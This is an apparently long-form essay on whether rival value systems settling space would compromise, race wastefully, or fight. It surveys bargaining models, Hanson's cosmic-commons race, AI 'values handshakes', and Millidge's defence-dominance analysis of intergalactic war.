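Even if the factions reached an agreement, they would have difficulty enforcing it. Each faction could send inspectors to distant galaxies to check that the inhabitants were keeping their promises, but Tomasik asks what would stop the hosts from destroying the inspectors. The hosts might have to prove at the next congress that they had not interfered, and it's unclear how anyone could verify the proof. If the congress discovered a violation at the edge of the supercluster, its response would arrive at least 110 million years after the offense.

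Values could also drift during talks this slow, and Tomasik thinks such drift is hard to prevent in complex minds that keep learning. The inhabitants of a galaxy might agree to protect wild ecosystems, and 110 million years later those living there might no longer understand why.

His preferred solution is to mix the factions, so that ecologists and welfarists live in every galaxy and can watch each other locally. Most bargaining would then happen at short range, as if intergalactic communication didn't exist. But one faction might wipe out the other in some galaxy, and distant galaxies might never find out or be unable to do anything about it. The factions could also divide space before anyone leaves.

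Distance can keep a war going after both sides want it to end. In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after negotiators signed a peace treaty in Ghent, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. A fleet sent to Andromeda at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take about 2,525,000 years to arrive. If its home government made peace more than 25,000 years after the launch, the order to turn back would arrive after the fleet did. But slow communication doesn't cause war by itself, because no fleet can travel faster than a message, and the distances that delay peace talks also delay attacks.

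### Competition may favor values that expand and fight

Peaceful value systems might compromise with each other and still lose ground to others that never stop expanding. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming produced more food from the same land. Farmers therefore had larger populations and tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over territory. After thousands of years, almost everyone was a farmer, although humanity had never decided to farm.

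Assadi uses the term "value erosion" for competition that permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could achieve. This could happen, for example, during the settlement of space, if groups that use all their resources to multiply and claim territory gradually displace groups that use some of theirs for anything else. Aims other than expansion might eventually disappear.

Even a small advantage could matter. Suppose that groups devoted to expansion start with one thousandth as much territory as everyone else but grow 1 per cent more per century. If nothing else limits their growth, they will have about 21 times as much territory after 100,000 years.

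This process may be more powerful than it has seemed in recent history. Assadi points out that people today are far richer than subsistence requires, so societies can keep practices that put them at a disadvantage. Technology also changes so quickly that competition has little time to weed out the less effective institutions at each stage. If economic growth and invention eventually slow or stop, both protections could disappear. A way of life that won under those conditions might stay dominant indefinitely.

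Assadi identifies three things that could prevent this outcome: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage for defenders that lets each community ignore competitive pressure. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least the probability that all three are missing. If the first has a 50 per cent chance of failing to appear, and each of the others has the same chance given that the earlier ones are missing, this minimum is 12.5 per cent. For it to fall below 1 per cent, each of those chances would have to be about 20 per cent. Assadi argues that dismissing the possibility requires quite a lot of confidence, though he doesn't defend any particular estimate.

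An evolutionary future need not be violent, since digital workers might compete by becoming more diligent and never fight anyone. But evolution doesn't inherently favor peace. Where force is an effective way to gain territory, as it was for early farmers, competition would favor value systems whose adherents are willing to use it.

Carlsmith asks whether good values would have any inherent disadvantage in such a contest. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has described a "strategy-stealing assumption", under which they would not. On this assumption, a utilitarian and a paperclip-maximizing machine could gather territory, arm and negotiate in the same ways, and would differ only in how they used what they won.

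Carlsmith's locust-like value systems are a possible counterexample. Locusts might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Nobody who wanted the galaxy for some further purpose would do this, not even the paperclip maker. If burning galaxies did speed up expansion, locusts would have an advantage that no one else was willing to match. A commenter on the talk adds that a race to launch probes early could put cautious or reflective groups at a disadvantage.

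Torres's critic Ćirković gives this view some support. He argues that a mind devoted to building spaceships would easily defeat one devoted to making paperclips, so pointless goals like making paperclips would die out. He means this as reassurance that the future will not contain every kind of strange mind. But it also implies that competition would keep shaping values after minds are no longer biological, and competition might favor minds that build warships too. That is hard to reconcile with his expectation that advanced minds would leave aggression behind.

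The main reply is that mature agents could lock in their values and then compete as hard as anyone. Assadi gives reasons to think an artificial general intelligence could lock in its values. It need not age or die, it could use error correction to preserve its goals, and if the goals drifted anyway, its operators might be able to restore an earlier version.

Carl Shulman had worked out the second part in 2012 on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagines two civilisations that start settling an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people living rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies and only then start creating happy lives.

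Each Eudaimonian probe would need to carry instructions to do this. Shulman guesses that the instructions would add about a billionth to the probe's data and might slow the probe by about a trillionth, since data is only a small part of it. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be one hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days at the speed of light. Random variation in the distances between stars would matter far more.

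The expansion of space puts galaxies more than a few billion light-years away out of reach, so the civilisations would run out of unclaimed territory before such a small handicap could decide the outcome. If there were unlimited territory to claim, the faster civilisation would eventually surround the slower one.

A commenter on the post, apparently the economist Robin Hanson, accepted much of this but said that the Eudaimonians would need much foresight and self-control, as well as a large share of the frontier at the start. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

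His argument works well if a probe only has to carry a file of instructions for a few billion years, but it is less clear that it works for minds that redesign themselves on the way. Error correction can keep a file unchanged, but a more capable successor has to interpret the file in circumstances its designers never imagined. A civilisation that checks whether each new generation shares its values might expand more slowly than one that doesn't care. Checking could take a much larger share of its resources than Shulman's trillionth, and nobody knows how to estimate that share.

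Fixed values also wouldn't guarantee peace. Human quarrels often fade because the people who cared about them die and their grandchildren want other things. If the deep ecologists and the animal welfarists both fixed their values, their quarrel could never fade this way, and any peace would have to last without either side changing its mind.

### A race that burns what it is for

The peaceful but wasteful race to colonise the universe that Carlsmith describes goes back to Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). A commons is a resource that anyone can take, such as an unregulated fishery, and each user has an incentive to take more before others do. In Hanson's version, colonists reach an oasis, which is a star or other rich source of matter and energy, and use it to launch probes towards further oases. The fastest probes claim the new territory, and their descendants launch the next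 wave. After enough generations, the frontier is occupied by those who use the most resources to get ahead.

Shulman gives examples of how extreme this could become. Colonists behind the frontier might take apart solar systems to build multistage rockets, each with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of catching up. They might dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes, then send the leading colonists advice that would make them a trillionth faster for a short time.

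In a 2026 online discussion, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a simple model of how much a race could waste. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy by using up part of what they own. If A uses up a and B uses up b, then A gets a share a/(a + b) of the second galaxy, the same contest rule as in Skaperdas's model of arming. A therefore ends up with:

0.5 − a + a/(a + b)

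As in Skaperdas's model, each player does best to spend resources equal to a quarter of the contested prize, which here is half of what it owned. They then split the second galaxy equally, so each finishes with 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 galaxies. If they had agreed to split it without a race, each would have had a full galaxy.

The more players there are, the more they would waste. Under the same contest rule, n players would together spend resources equal to (n − 1)/n of the contested galaxy. Ten players who each started with a tenth of the first galaxy would use up nine tenths of it, and each would end up with 0.11 of a galaxy instead of 0.2.

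The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the same discussion that he used to think Hanson was probably right, but now gives only about a 30 per cent chance that an uncoordinated settlement of the galaxy would waste most of its resources. He had noticed that Hanson's papers never estimate what fraction would be lost. Despite the title, they are compatible with losing less than a millionth of the resources. For example, colonists might use nearly all the galaxy's starlight during the race but leave almost everything else for later.

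A rough calculation supports this. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years. If colonists used all of its light for 100,000 years, the time light takes to cross the Milky Way, they would use a hundred-thousandth of the light it ever produces. That is less than a hundred-millionth of the energy contained in the star's mass. A sufficiently advanced civilisation might be able to extract most of that energy.

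Ord also doubts that going faster would justify using much of the galaxy's resources. The kinetic energy of a probe of mass m moving at speed v is (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). As v approaches c, the energy grows without limit while the travel time hardly changes. The table shows this for a trip to Andromeda.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Kinetic energy (multiples of mc²) | Arrival after a light signal (years) |
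|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 278,000 |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 25,300 |
| 0.999 | 21.4 | 2,500 |
| 0.9999 | 69.7 | 250 |

A probe travelling at 0.999 of light speed needs about 3.5 times as much energy as one at 0.99, and it arrives less than 1 per cent sooner. Increasing the speed to 0.9999 more than triples the energy again and reduces the travel time by less than 0.1 per cent. Ord adds that faster probes would need better shielding.

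A 1 per cent gain in speed could still be decisive if two rivals launch at the same time, because it saves nearly 23,000 years on the way to Andromeda. Whoever arrived first could use that time to fortify the galaxy. Rivals therefore still have an incentive to go faster despite diminishing returns, but an early launch soon becomes worth more than extra speed. A probe that leaves at 0.99 of light speed with a lead of more than 25,300 years will beat any later rival, however much energy the rival uses.

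Making a few probes faster would also take only a tiny share of a galaxy's energy. A 1,000-tonne probe travelling at 0.9999 of light speed has about as much kinetic energy as the Sun gives off in a sixtieth of a second. Losses at launch and fuel for slowing down would add to this, perhaps enormously, but even a million times as much energy would equal less than five hours of the Sun's output.

Colonists might use up resources by sending more ships. Dai accepted that pushing for ever more speed would stop being useful, but suggested that colonists could gain an advantage by sending more colony ships, with warships to escort them. Ord agreed that contests over each new star system might be very wasteful, though he didn't know whether the argument works.

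The waste from such contests depends on how much the players own when they compete. In Dai's model, the second galaxy is only as large as the first. If the same two players competed for 100 new galaxies at once, each would want to spend 25 galaxies on the race but would own only half of one, so each would spend everything. They would lose one galaxy out of 101, or about 1 per cent. If they competed for the 100 galaxies one after another, drawing on earlier winnings and treating each contest separately, they would use up half a galaxy each time, or about half of everything in the end.

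Ord thinks settling the Milky Way would be more like the single contest. Probes could probably reach every star in one or two hops, which he thinks would be more efficient than spreading from each star to its neighbors. There would then be too few generations for competition to produce locust-like behavior. He is less certain of this for travel between galaxies.

Dai thinks longer journeys could look more like the series of contests. Launching a colony ship directly may be impossible or uncompetitive beyond some distance, and he gives ten times the average distance between neighboring galaxies as an example. Colonies behind the frontier would then keep finding new targets within range. They would also need a way to use up a star quickly, since stars naturally release their energy over billions of years. Dai suggests they might feed matter into small black holes, which convert mass into radiation.

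Even a long series of contests would end. Shulman points out that the benefits of burning resources fall as the accessible universe fills up, because each new colony can have fewer descendants. The Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last oases they reached, and could cut back well before then. Locusts would keep burning whatever they held, so the loss also depends on how much territory they had taken. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that space favors defenders at perhaps 80 per cent, and so expects unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by about a fifth.

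All of these estimates are guesses. Ord says we are quite ignorant about the subject and have no strong arguments either way, though he thinks extreme waste is plausible enough to be worth investigating. Some of the uncertainty is about physics, such as how far a probe can travel in one flight and how quickly anyone could turn a star's mass into usable energy. These questions might be easier to answer than whether minds can keep the same values for a billion years.

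## The view that rivals would settle because compromise pays

Rivals who settle can share the resources they would otherwise lose in a long war or race. Fearon's case for a peaceful deal relies only on this saving. Tomasik adds that two value systems are rarely exact opposites, so a deal can often give each side more than it would expect from a fight, even if fighting consumed no resources.

### A deal worth more than half a victory

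When the deep ecologists and the animal welfarists race for total control with even odds of winning, each side has an expected value of 50 out of 100. Tomasik looks for a better deal by asking what the ecologists care about most. They may value diversity of species more than the number of organisms, and big, majestic animals more than termites and cockroaches. Some might be satisfied with lifelike robots, or with simulations of wild nature that leave out the suffering.

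The welfarists could therefore eliminate 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, choosing the ones that matter least to the ecologists, such as insects that the big animals don't depend on. They would keep some of each kind for diversity. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would find this about 60 per cent as good as total victory. The welfarists would also get about 60 per cent, so both sides would do better than the 50 per cent they expect from the race.

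He invented these numbers, but the reason both sides gain is fairly general: each gives up the things that it values least and the other side values most. Let W be the value of an outcome to the welfarists and E its value to the ecologists. If they fight for everything, their expected values lie somewhere on the straight line E = 100 − W, depending on the odds. The possible deals lie on a curve that bulges above this line (a "concave" curve). Tomasik uses this formula as an illustration:

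E = 100 − W²/100

On this curve, raising the welfarists from 0 to 10 takes only 1 point from the ecologists, because the welfarists start with the changes that the ecologists mind least. Raising the welfarists from 90 to 100 takes 19 points from the ecologists. A deal worth 60 to the welfarists leaves the ecologists with 64, compared with 40 on the straight line.

### Why the division follows power

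Many points on the curve give both sides more than 50. To choose among them, Tomasik uses a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains compared with fighting. At even odds, this gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63.

Now suppose that the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, so that they expect 80 from a fight and the welfarists expect 20. The ecologists would refuse a compromise worth about 62 to each side, though it may seem fair, because they expect 18 points more from fighting. Nash's rule now gives the stronger side far more, with about 89 for the ecologists and about 33 for the welfarists, but both still gain compared with fighting.

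Tomasik summarises this as "might makes right" and says that we may not like it, but there seems to be no way around it. Someone who gives every animal equal moral weight can still get only as much for animals as their faction is strong enough to obtain. Animals have no bargaining power, so the deal reflects their interests only to the extent that one of the parties cares about them.

A group that expects to grow stronger may also have reason to delay a settlement. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but could grow a lot, so he wouldn't want it to settle early for too little. He compares it to a startup deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, but by 2012 its market value was below that. If two rivals each expect to become the stronger one, both may put off a deal they would otherwise accept.

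### Could a side be too good at fighting to settle?

Robin Hanson made the broader claim, in a 2009 blog post called *Prefer Peace*, that every side in a conflict can expect to get more of what it wants from compromise than from all-out conflict. He meant this to cover more than wars, and complained that people who oppose bloodshed still admire peacemakers far less than those who take sides and win.

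His colleague Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that some people may have a comparative advantage in conflict, or at least expect to have one. He added that one willing combatant is enough to start a fight.

Suppose that A is skilled enough to win a war against B 95 per cent of the time, and that the war would cost A 2 per cent of the prize and B 4 per cent. Fighting is then worth 93 per cent of the prize to A and 1 per cent to B. Any deal that gives A between 93 and 99 per cent, and B the rest, is better for both than fighting. A's skill gets it a much larger share but doesn't give it a reason to reject every deal.

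Even if war used up none of A's resources, A would accept anything above 95 per cent and B would still accept anything above 1 per cent. But an Econlib reader pointed out that negotiating also uses up resources, so a side that would use very few in a war may use just as many reaching a deal.

Another reader asked what a compromise between settlers and Native Americans would have looked like, since the settlers took so much by force. A third replied that the Native Americans would have been better off giving up most of their land in exchange for a guarantee that they could keep the rest without conflict. But perhaps no one could have given them that guarantee, since the United States broke many of the treaties it signed with them.

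Hanson conceded in his reply to Caplan that deals are not always enforceable, that showing interest in a deal can send the wrong signal, and that a side may need to threaten conflict to get the best terms. He still maintained that for any conflict, there is some deal that each party would prefer. Caplan doubts that people will choose such deals.

Caplan also suggested treating individual troublemakers as separate sides. Hanson's reasoning implies that some deal would satisfy each of them too, but finding it becomes harder as their number grows. And if good fighters get larger shares, people have a reason to become good fighters. In Skaperdas's model, rivals who divide a prize according to their strength spend half of it on arms without going to war.

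If compromise is so attractive, it should be common. Tomasik wonders why two evenly matched bull seals injure each other instead of splitting a harem of 100 cows. He also cites Toby Ord's 2008 proposal that charities for and against gun control could give the parts of their budgets that cancel out to a cause they both support, such as aid to poor countries. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that arranges this. Perhaps each side overrates how much it achieves per dollar, or donors care more about showing their allegiance than about changing policy.

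People often compromise in legislatures, business and diplomacy. Tomasik suggests that we may notice mainly the cases where bargaining fails. He also gives a simple evolutionary game in which compromise is stable. Animals compete for a prize worth 2, and an injury counts as −4. "Hawks" always fight, so two hawks get an average of −1 each. "Doves" back down from hawks and get 0. A third type fights both hawks and doves but shares the prize with its own kind, for 1 each. Once everyone is of this third type, a new hawk gets −1 and a new dove gets 0, both less than 1, so neither can spread.

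The animals in this game have no goodwill towards outsiders. But they must be able to recognise their own kind, because the arrangement would break down if a hawk could pass as a sharer.

### Merging instead of dividing

A "values handshake" would settle a conflict by merging the two sides into one, whereas most peace deals leave two parties who have to keep dealing with each other. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* describes it as a form of trade between superintelligences, machines far more capable than any human. In its example, taken from the blogger Scott Alexander, humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. Both can predict that the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so they rewrite themselves as a single new AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks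 in a 60-40 mix.

Alexander points out that the new AI could use each resource for whichever product it suits better, without needing to trade, and would present a united front to any third party. It would also remove the risk that a losing AI does something desperate, such as destroying the universe to spite the winner.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs' choice between trading and merging to the one companies face. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but increases agency costs, the losses that arise when employees and managers pursue their own interests instead of the owners'. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs. He later argued, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, that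 AIs will probably coordinate far more easily than humans can, for example by combining their utility functions, which assign each outcome a number according to how good it is for the agent.

Combining utility functions takes some care. Suppose that a unit of matter can become either one paperclip or one thumbtack, and that the merged AI values each paperclip at 0.6 and each thumbtack at 0.4. It will make only paperclips, because it values them more. To get a 60-40 mix, it would need a different goal, such as maximising p^0.6 × t^0.4, where p and t are the numbers of paperclips and thumbtacks. This product is highest when 60 per cent of the matter goes to paperclips.

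The ecologists and the welfarists face a similar problem when their odds of victory are 80-20. If their joint AI maximises 0.8E + 0.2W, it will choose an outcome worth about 98 to the ecologists and 12.5 to the welfarists. The welfarists would refuse to merge because they expected 20 from fighting. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce the same deal as Nash's rule, worth about 89 to the ecologists and 33 to the welfarists. The two sides therefore have to bargain over the weights rather than copy them from the odds of victory.

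Fixed weights can also be a mistake if the sides hold different beliefs. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi covers an agent that acts for several parties and never misses a chance to help one of them without making another worse off. If the parties share the same beliefs, such an agent maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this no longer holds when the parties' beliefs differ.

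In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weighting of their utilities produces this policy, because the robot has to give more weight to whoever predicted the colour better, which amounts to settling a bet between them.

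Rivals who disagree about the future could make a deal more attractive to both by including such bets. But one of them will lose, and in this example the loser gets no cake. *Servant of Many Masters* notes that the parties must still be willing to honour the contract after its bets are settled. Critch mainly wanted to prevent an arms race between nations that cannot agree on what a jointly owned AI should do and therefore build separate ones.

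### How value grows with resources

Alice values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30, so she prefers half to a coin toss for the whole, which is worth 15 to her. She has diminishing returns because the second half adds less value than the first. How much rivals gain by dividing a prize depends heavily on whether their values also have diminishing returns.

The table shows three possibilities for two evenly matched rivals. Each values having everything at 1, and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources before the winner took the rest.

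| Value rises with | Sure half | Free coin toss for everything | War for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of resources (diminishing returns) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Resources (linear returns) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Square of resources (increasing returns) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

If rivals have diminishing returns, dividing the prize is worth much more to them than fighting for it, mostly because they avoid the gamble. If their returns are linear, a guaranteed half is worth the same as an even chance of winning all of it, so a settlement saves only what the war would have destroyed.

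The third row describes Tomasik's agent, which values a happy brain by the square of its size. Two such agents would prefer this war to an equal division of the matter. They would prefer division only if war destroyed more than about 29 per cent of the matter.

Tomasik thinks diminishing returns are common. Many egoists, for example, might be content with one immortal copy of themselves and perhaps a few backups. An egoist like this would have almost no chance of winning a fight for the universe, but a deal could give her nearly everything she wants with a tiny share of the resources. Tomasik says it is enough for one side to be averse to gambling, as with insurance, which works even though the insurer doesn't mind the risk.

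The curve for the ecologists and the welfarists fits this pattern, since it is the one we would get if the ecologists had linear returns and the welfarists' value rose with the square root of their resources. But the side that dislikes gambling is also in a weaker bargaining position. At even odds, Nash's rule would give the welfarists only about 37 per cent of the resources, though that is still worth 61 to them.

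Rivals with linear returns can also gain from a deal if they want different things. Tomasik imagines a race between agents that want to make paperclips and agents that want to create happy lives. The first group needs planets that contain iron and carbon, and the second needs stars to power its simulations. Suppose the planets account for 80 per cent of the universe's value to the paperclip makers and the stars for 20 per cent, while the other group has the opposite priorities. Each group would get 50 out of 100 if they split everything equally, but 80 if the paperclip makers took the planets and the other group took the stars.

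This gain disappears if both sides want the same resources for incompatible uses. Tomasik accepts in a footnote that rivals gain nothing by dividing a prize instead of gambling for all of it if their aims are completely exclusive and they value each additional unit of resources as much as the last. Their only reason to settle is then to avoid the losses from fighting.

Sometimes the same matter can serve both rivals' aims. Tomasik imagines a paperclip maker with twice the power of a staple maker. Dividing resources in proportion to power would give the staple maker a third, in line with its chance of victory. If paperclips could be fitted inside staples, the staple maker could offer to do this in return for more than a third, and both would be better off.

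### Why great wealth might leave less to trade

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, considers how much people with different moral views could gain from trading in a world with superintelligence. In the most hopeful case, people with fairly ordinary moral views might want only the Milky Way, while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, take all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups would then get nearly the best future they could hope for.

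Groups could also trade because some are more patient than others, or more willing to take risks. A single use of resources might also satisfy two views at once, which Forethought calls a "hybrid good". For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might both be happy with a society whose members are very blissful and very wise. Superintelligence could make such deals easier to find and enforce, though Forethought worries that threats could destroy much of what trade achieves.

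Forethought is much less hopeful about compromise between views that have linear returns and on which the distant future matters as much as the present. Each is likely to favour one very particular use of matter, so a hybrid of two such views would probably satisfy neither well. People with similar creeds may even have the least to trade. Two people who care most about worship, but worship different gods, want the same things for incompatible purposes, and either could probably make a better deal with an environmentalist than with the other.

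Great wealth could make linear values more common. Someone a billion times richer than people are today would soon satisfy any desires with diminishing returns and spend the rest of their wealth on something they never get enough of. This need not be altruistic, since they might collect galaxies or make endless copies of themselves. Forethought notes that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth at a 5 per cent return, but give away only around $50 billion. Its rough guess is that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with approximately linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, about one in 100 people with linear preferences would be.

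Tomasik's case would be weaker if linear values were widespread, and weakest where it matters most, when factions are dividing galaxies. Two factions on a single planet may have diminishing returns and plenty to trade, but at the scale of galaxies the curve of possible deals may be close to a straight line, leaving little to gain from trade. Forethought points out that bargaining now could produce very different results from bargaining later, when everyone has already met the desires that take few resources to satisfy. This is a reason to settle early, which conflicts with Tomasik's advice that a growing movement shouldn't commit to a deal too soon.

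But rivals with little to trade may still have no reason to fight. Forethought asks whether trade could make the future nearly as good as possible, which is a much higher standard than peace. By settling, rivals with linear returns would still save whatever a war would destroy, and an evenly matched war of attrition can use up the whole value of the prize. Their reason to settle is weak only if war would destroy little compared with what is at stake.

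Forethought mentions an exception only in passing. Some people might want to have more of something than their rivals, such as art installations the size of galaxies. If each side cares only about its lead over the other, any gain for one is a loss for the other, and a war in which both lose the same amount leaves the lead unchanged. No deal could then be better than war for both sides, however destructive the war was.

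## The view that defence, distance or an early victory would end the fighting

Rivals who never agree on a compromise might still not fight for long, because neither can do the other much harm. This view requires only that space be defence-dominant, meaning that holding a settled place takes far fewer resources than capturing it. It doesn't depend on goodwill or on anyone keeping a promise. Other writers expect the fighting to end because one side will win early and then prevent any serious rival from appearing.

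The AI researcher Beren Millidge made the most detailed case for defence in an analysis of intergalactic war published in November 2025, which Rob Wiblin discussed in a 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Millidge imagines that one civilisation controls the Milky Way and another controls the Andromeda Galaxy. They are about equally strong, can use the energy of all their stars, and have nothing important left to invent. Nothing travels faster than light. Millidge thinks this is one of the most favourable situations for an attacker, because the galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, which is close by intergalactic standards.

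### Beams, projectiles and invasion fleets

The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser. Each civilisation surrounds its stars with Dyson spheres, swarms of solar collectors that capture most of a star's light. The equipment that sends this power around a galaxy in peacetime could also beam it to another galaxy. Millidge supposes the attacker could deliver 10^35 watts to one target, roughly 1 per cent of the light from a galaxy like ours. The defender would get no warning, because no signal could arrive before the beam.

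Blowing the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 10^32 joules, which the beam, at 10^35 watts, would deliver in about a thousandth of a second. Millidge's figure of 10 microseconds and Wiblin's of a few microseconds are therefore too short, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

The other error is about how large the laser must be. Light spreads out as it travels, and a beam of wavelength λ that leaves an aperture of width D is roughly λL/D wide after a distance L. For green light travelling from Andromeda:

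width ≈ (5 × 10^−7 m) × (2.4 × 10^22 m) / D

A spot 300 kilometres wide therefore needs an aperture of about 40 million kilometres, more than a quarter of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge says thousands of kilometres would be enough. But his estimate for telescopes, which relies on the same physics, nearly matches the formula. He says that seeing details 1 kilometre across in Andromeda would take an array about 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

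The correction helps the defender only slightly. An array 40 million kilometres wide would cover less than a hundredth of a Dyson sphere as large as the Earth's orbit. A laser with an aperture of only 5,000 kilometres would produce a beam 2.4 million kilometres wide. At the full 10^35 watts, that beam would still destroy the Earth in about a minute. The correction matters mainly for small, well-shielded targets, which need a more concentrated beam.

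Movement protects the defender much better. The attacker sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can predict where stars will be after those 5 million years, but a habitat that changes its velocity by 1 kilometre per second could end up 17 light-years from its expected position.

Suppose the habitat has a shield of rock 1 metre thick, which takes about 3 × 10^10 joules per square metre to vaporise. To be sure of burning through the shield, the attacker would have to sweep a circle with a radius of 17 light-years. This would take about 750 years at 10^35 watts. Sweeping the whole disc of the Milky Way at the same power would take nearly 7 billion years, and a second metre of rock would double that.

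Millidge therefore advises a cautious civilisation to draw the hydrogen out of its stars and share it among billions of habitats on irregular orbits. But spreading out would slow down a large mind, which thinks faster when its parts are close together. The defender would also have to disperse before it saw any sign of war, since the beam might be the first sign.

The attacker could also use "relativistic kill vehicles", projectiles travelling at close to the speed of light. Their sensors and engines let them choose a target as they approach and steer towards it, so they can hit moving targets. But they are slower than light, so a defender that sees one leave Andromeda at 0.9 of light speed has more than 250,000 years to prepare.

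The defender only needs to make the projectile miss. If a laser reaches it three weeks before impact, a sideways push of about 5 centimetres per second will move it 100 kilometres off course. The projectile will steer back if it can, so the defender has to disable it or push it further than its engines can correct.

Suppose the projectile weighs 1,000 tonnes and has enough fuel to change its sideways velocity by 1 kilometre per second. A defender using only the pressure of light would need about 7 × 10^17 joules to overcome that change, if all the light hit the projectile from the side. Launching the projectile at 90% of the speed of light would take at least 170,000 times as much energy.

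Wiblin considers this difference in energy the core of the defender's advantage. It may be less decisive than it seems, because both amounts are tiny for a galactic civilisation. A trillion such projectiles would carry about as much energy as the attacker's laser puts out in one second. The defender's ability to find and hit nearly all the projectiles matters more, because a few may be enough to destroy something vital.

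Faster projectiles also give less warning. If the defender first sees a projectile 1,000 light-years away, it has about 111 years to respond at 0.9 of light speed, but only five weeks at 0.9999. The attacker needs about 54 times as much energy for the higher speed. Millidge would therefore place sensors far outside the galaxy and scatter dust along the likely approaches, which would damage incoming projectiles and make them glow.

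An invasion fleet has the hardest task because it must slow down. With a perfect antimatter engine, a ship arriving at 90% of light speed would need 3.4 tonnes of fuel to stop for every tonne it landed. With an engine whose exhaust leaves at 10% of light speed, it would need about 2.5 million tonnes. A magnetic sail could slow the ship by dragging on the thin gas between galaxies, but the drag would produce radiation that the defender could see. The fleet would then face an enemy with all its industry nearby, while the fleet's own supplies would be millions of years away.

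Millidge expects an attacker to send small self-replicating probes once bombardment has damaged the defences. Any probes that survived could build weapons from the wreckage and fire them with a delay of hundreds or thousands of years instead of millions. The defender would have to watch its whole galaxy for such probes, even while under attack.

### Whether conquest would pay

Millidge concludes that an attacker could badly hurt a civilisation it took by surprise but would be extremely unlikely to wipe out one that had prepared. The war might last millions or even billions of years, partly because the attacker would have to wait 5 million years after firing its lasers to see what they had hit. He expects the war to use up more resources than the attacker could gain, so that even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would make more of them if it did not attack.

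This last step is weaker than it looks, because a long war could use far less energy than a captured galaxy would provide. Suppose the attacker uses a tenth of its galaxy's starlight on the war for 10 million years, which equals 1 million years of full output. A captured galaxy might provide the same output for another 10 billion years. The war would then use only a ten-thousandth of the energy that winning would bring, so the attacker would gain energy on average if its chance of winning were better than 1 in 10,000.

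Conquest is therefore a bad idea only if the chance of success is almost zero or the war would do the attacker other serious harm. Retaliation could do such harm. Millidge advises defenders to keep enough weapons to strike back, and an attacker's stars are as easy to hit as anyone else's. The attacker would have to disperse its own population before starting the war, and might have to keep it dispersed for as long as the defender could still shoot.

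Strong defences can also make a war longer. Millidge points out that an attacker willing to use a small but noticeable part of its energy could bombard its neighbour more or less indefinitely. Rivals can fight a war of attrition for billions of years only if they use up very little each year, and a siege like this could meet that condition. It would last for a large share of the future but use up little of the future's resources, apart from what the defender lost by staying spread out.

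Millidge makes an exception for attackers who hate the defender for ideological reasons, and calls such attacks irrational. This exception may be the most important case in a conflict between value systems. The futurist Anders Sandberg imagines a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering and has a neighbour that causes a lot of it. This civilisation would want its neighbour to have fewer resources even if it couldn't take any of them for itself. Given its values, spending energy to reduce its neighbour's resources would not be irrational.

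Wiblin replies that such an attacker could probably get what it wanted with fewer resources by negotiating or trading. He adds that its campaign would be visible across the universe, so others might intervene. But the attacker might not trust the neighbor's promises, and help could take millions of years to arrive.

The other exception is an unprepared defender, such as humanity, since everyone lives on or near a planet whose path is easy to predict. Millidge takes some comfort from Earth's survival. Forests and reefs have made life on Earth visible from other galaxies for hundreds of millions of years, and nobody has fired on it. This is some evidence that no powerful and genocidal civilisation is nearby, but it is little evidence about rivals that might arise from Earth.

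The analysis also assumes that the two sides are equally strong. Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, roughly estimates that in a war between two star systems that have both built Dyson swarms, the defender could hold off an attacker five times as strong, and perhaps one 20 times as strong. That would keep equals safe from each other, but a faction with 100 systems could still overwhelm its neighbors one at a time unless they helped each other.

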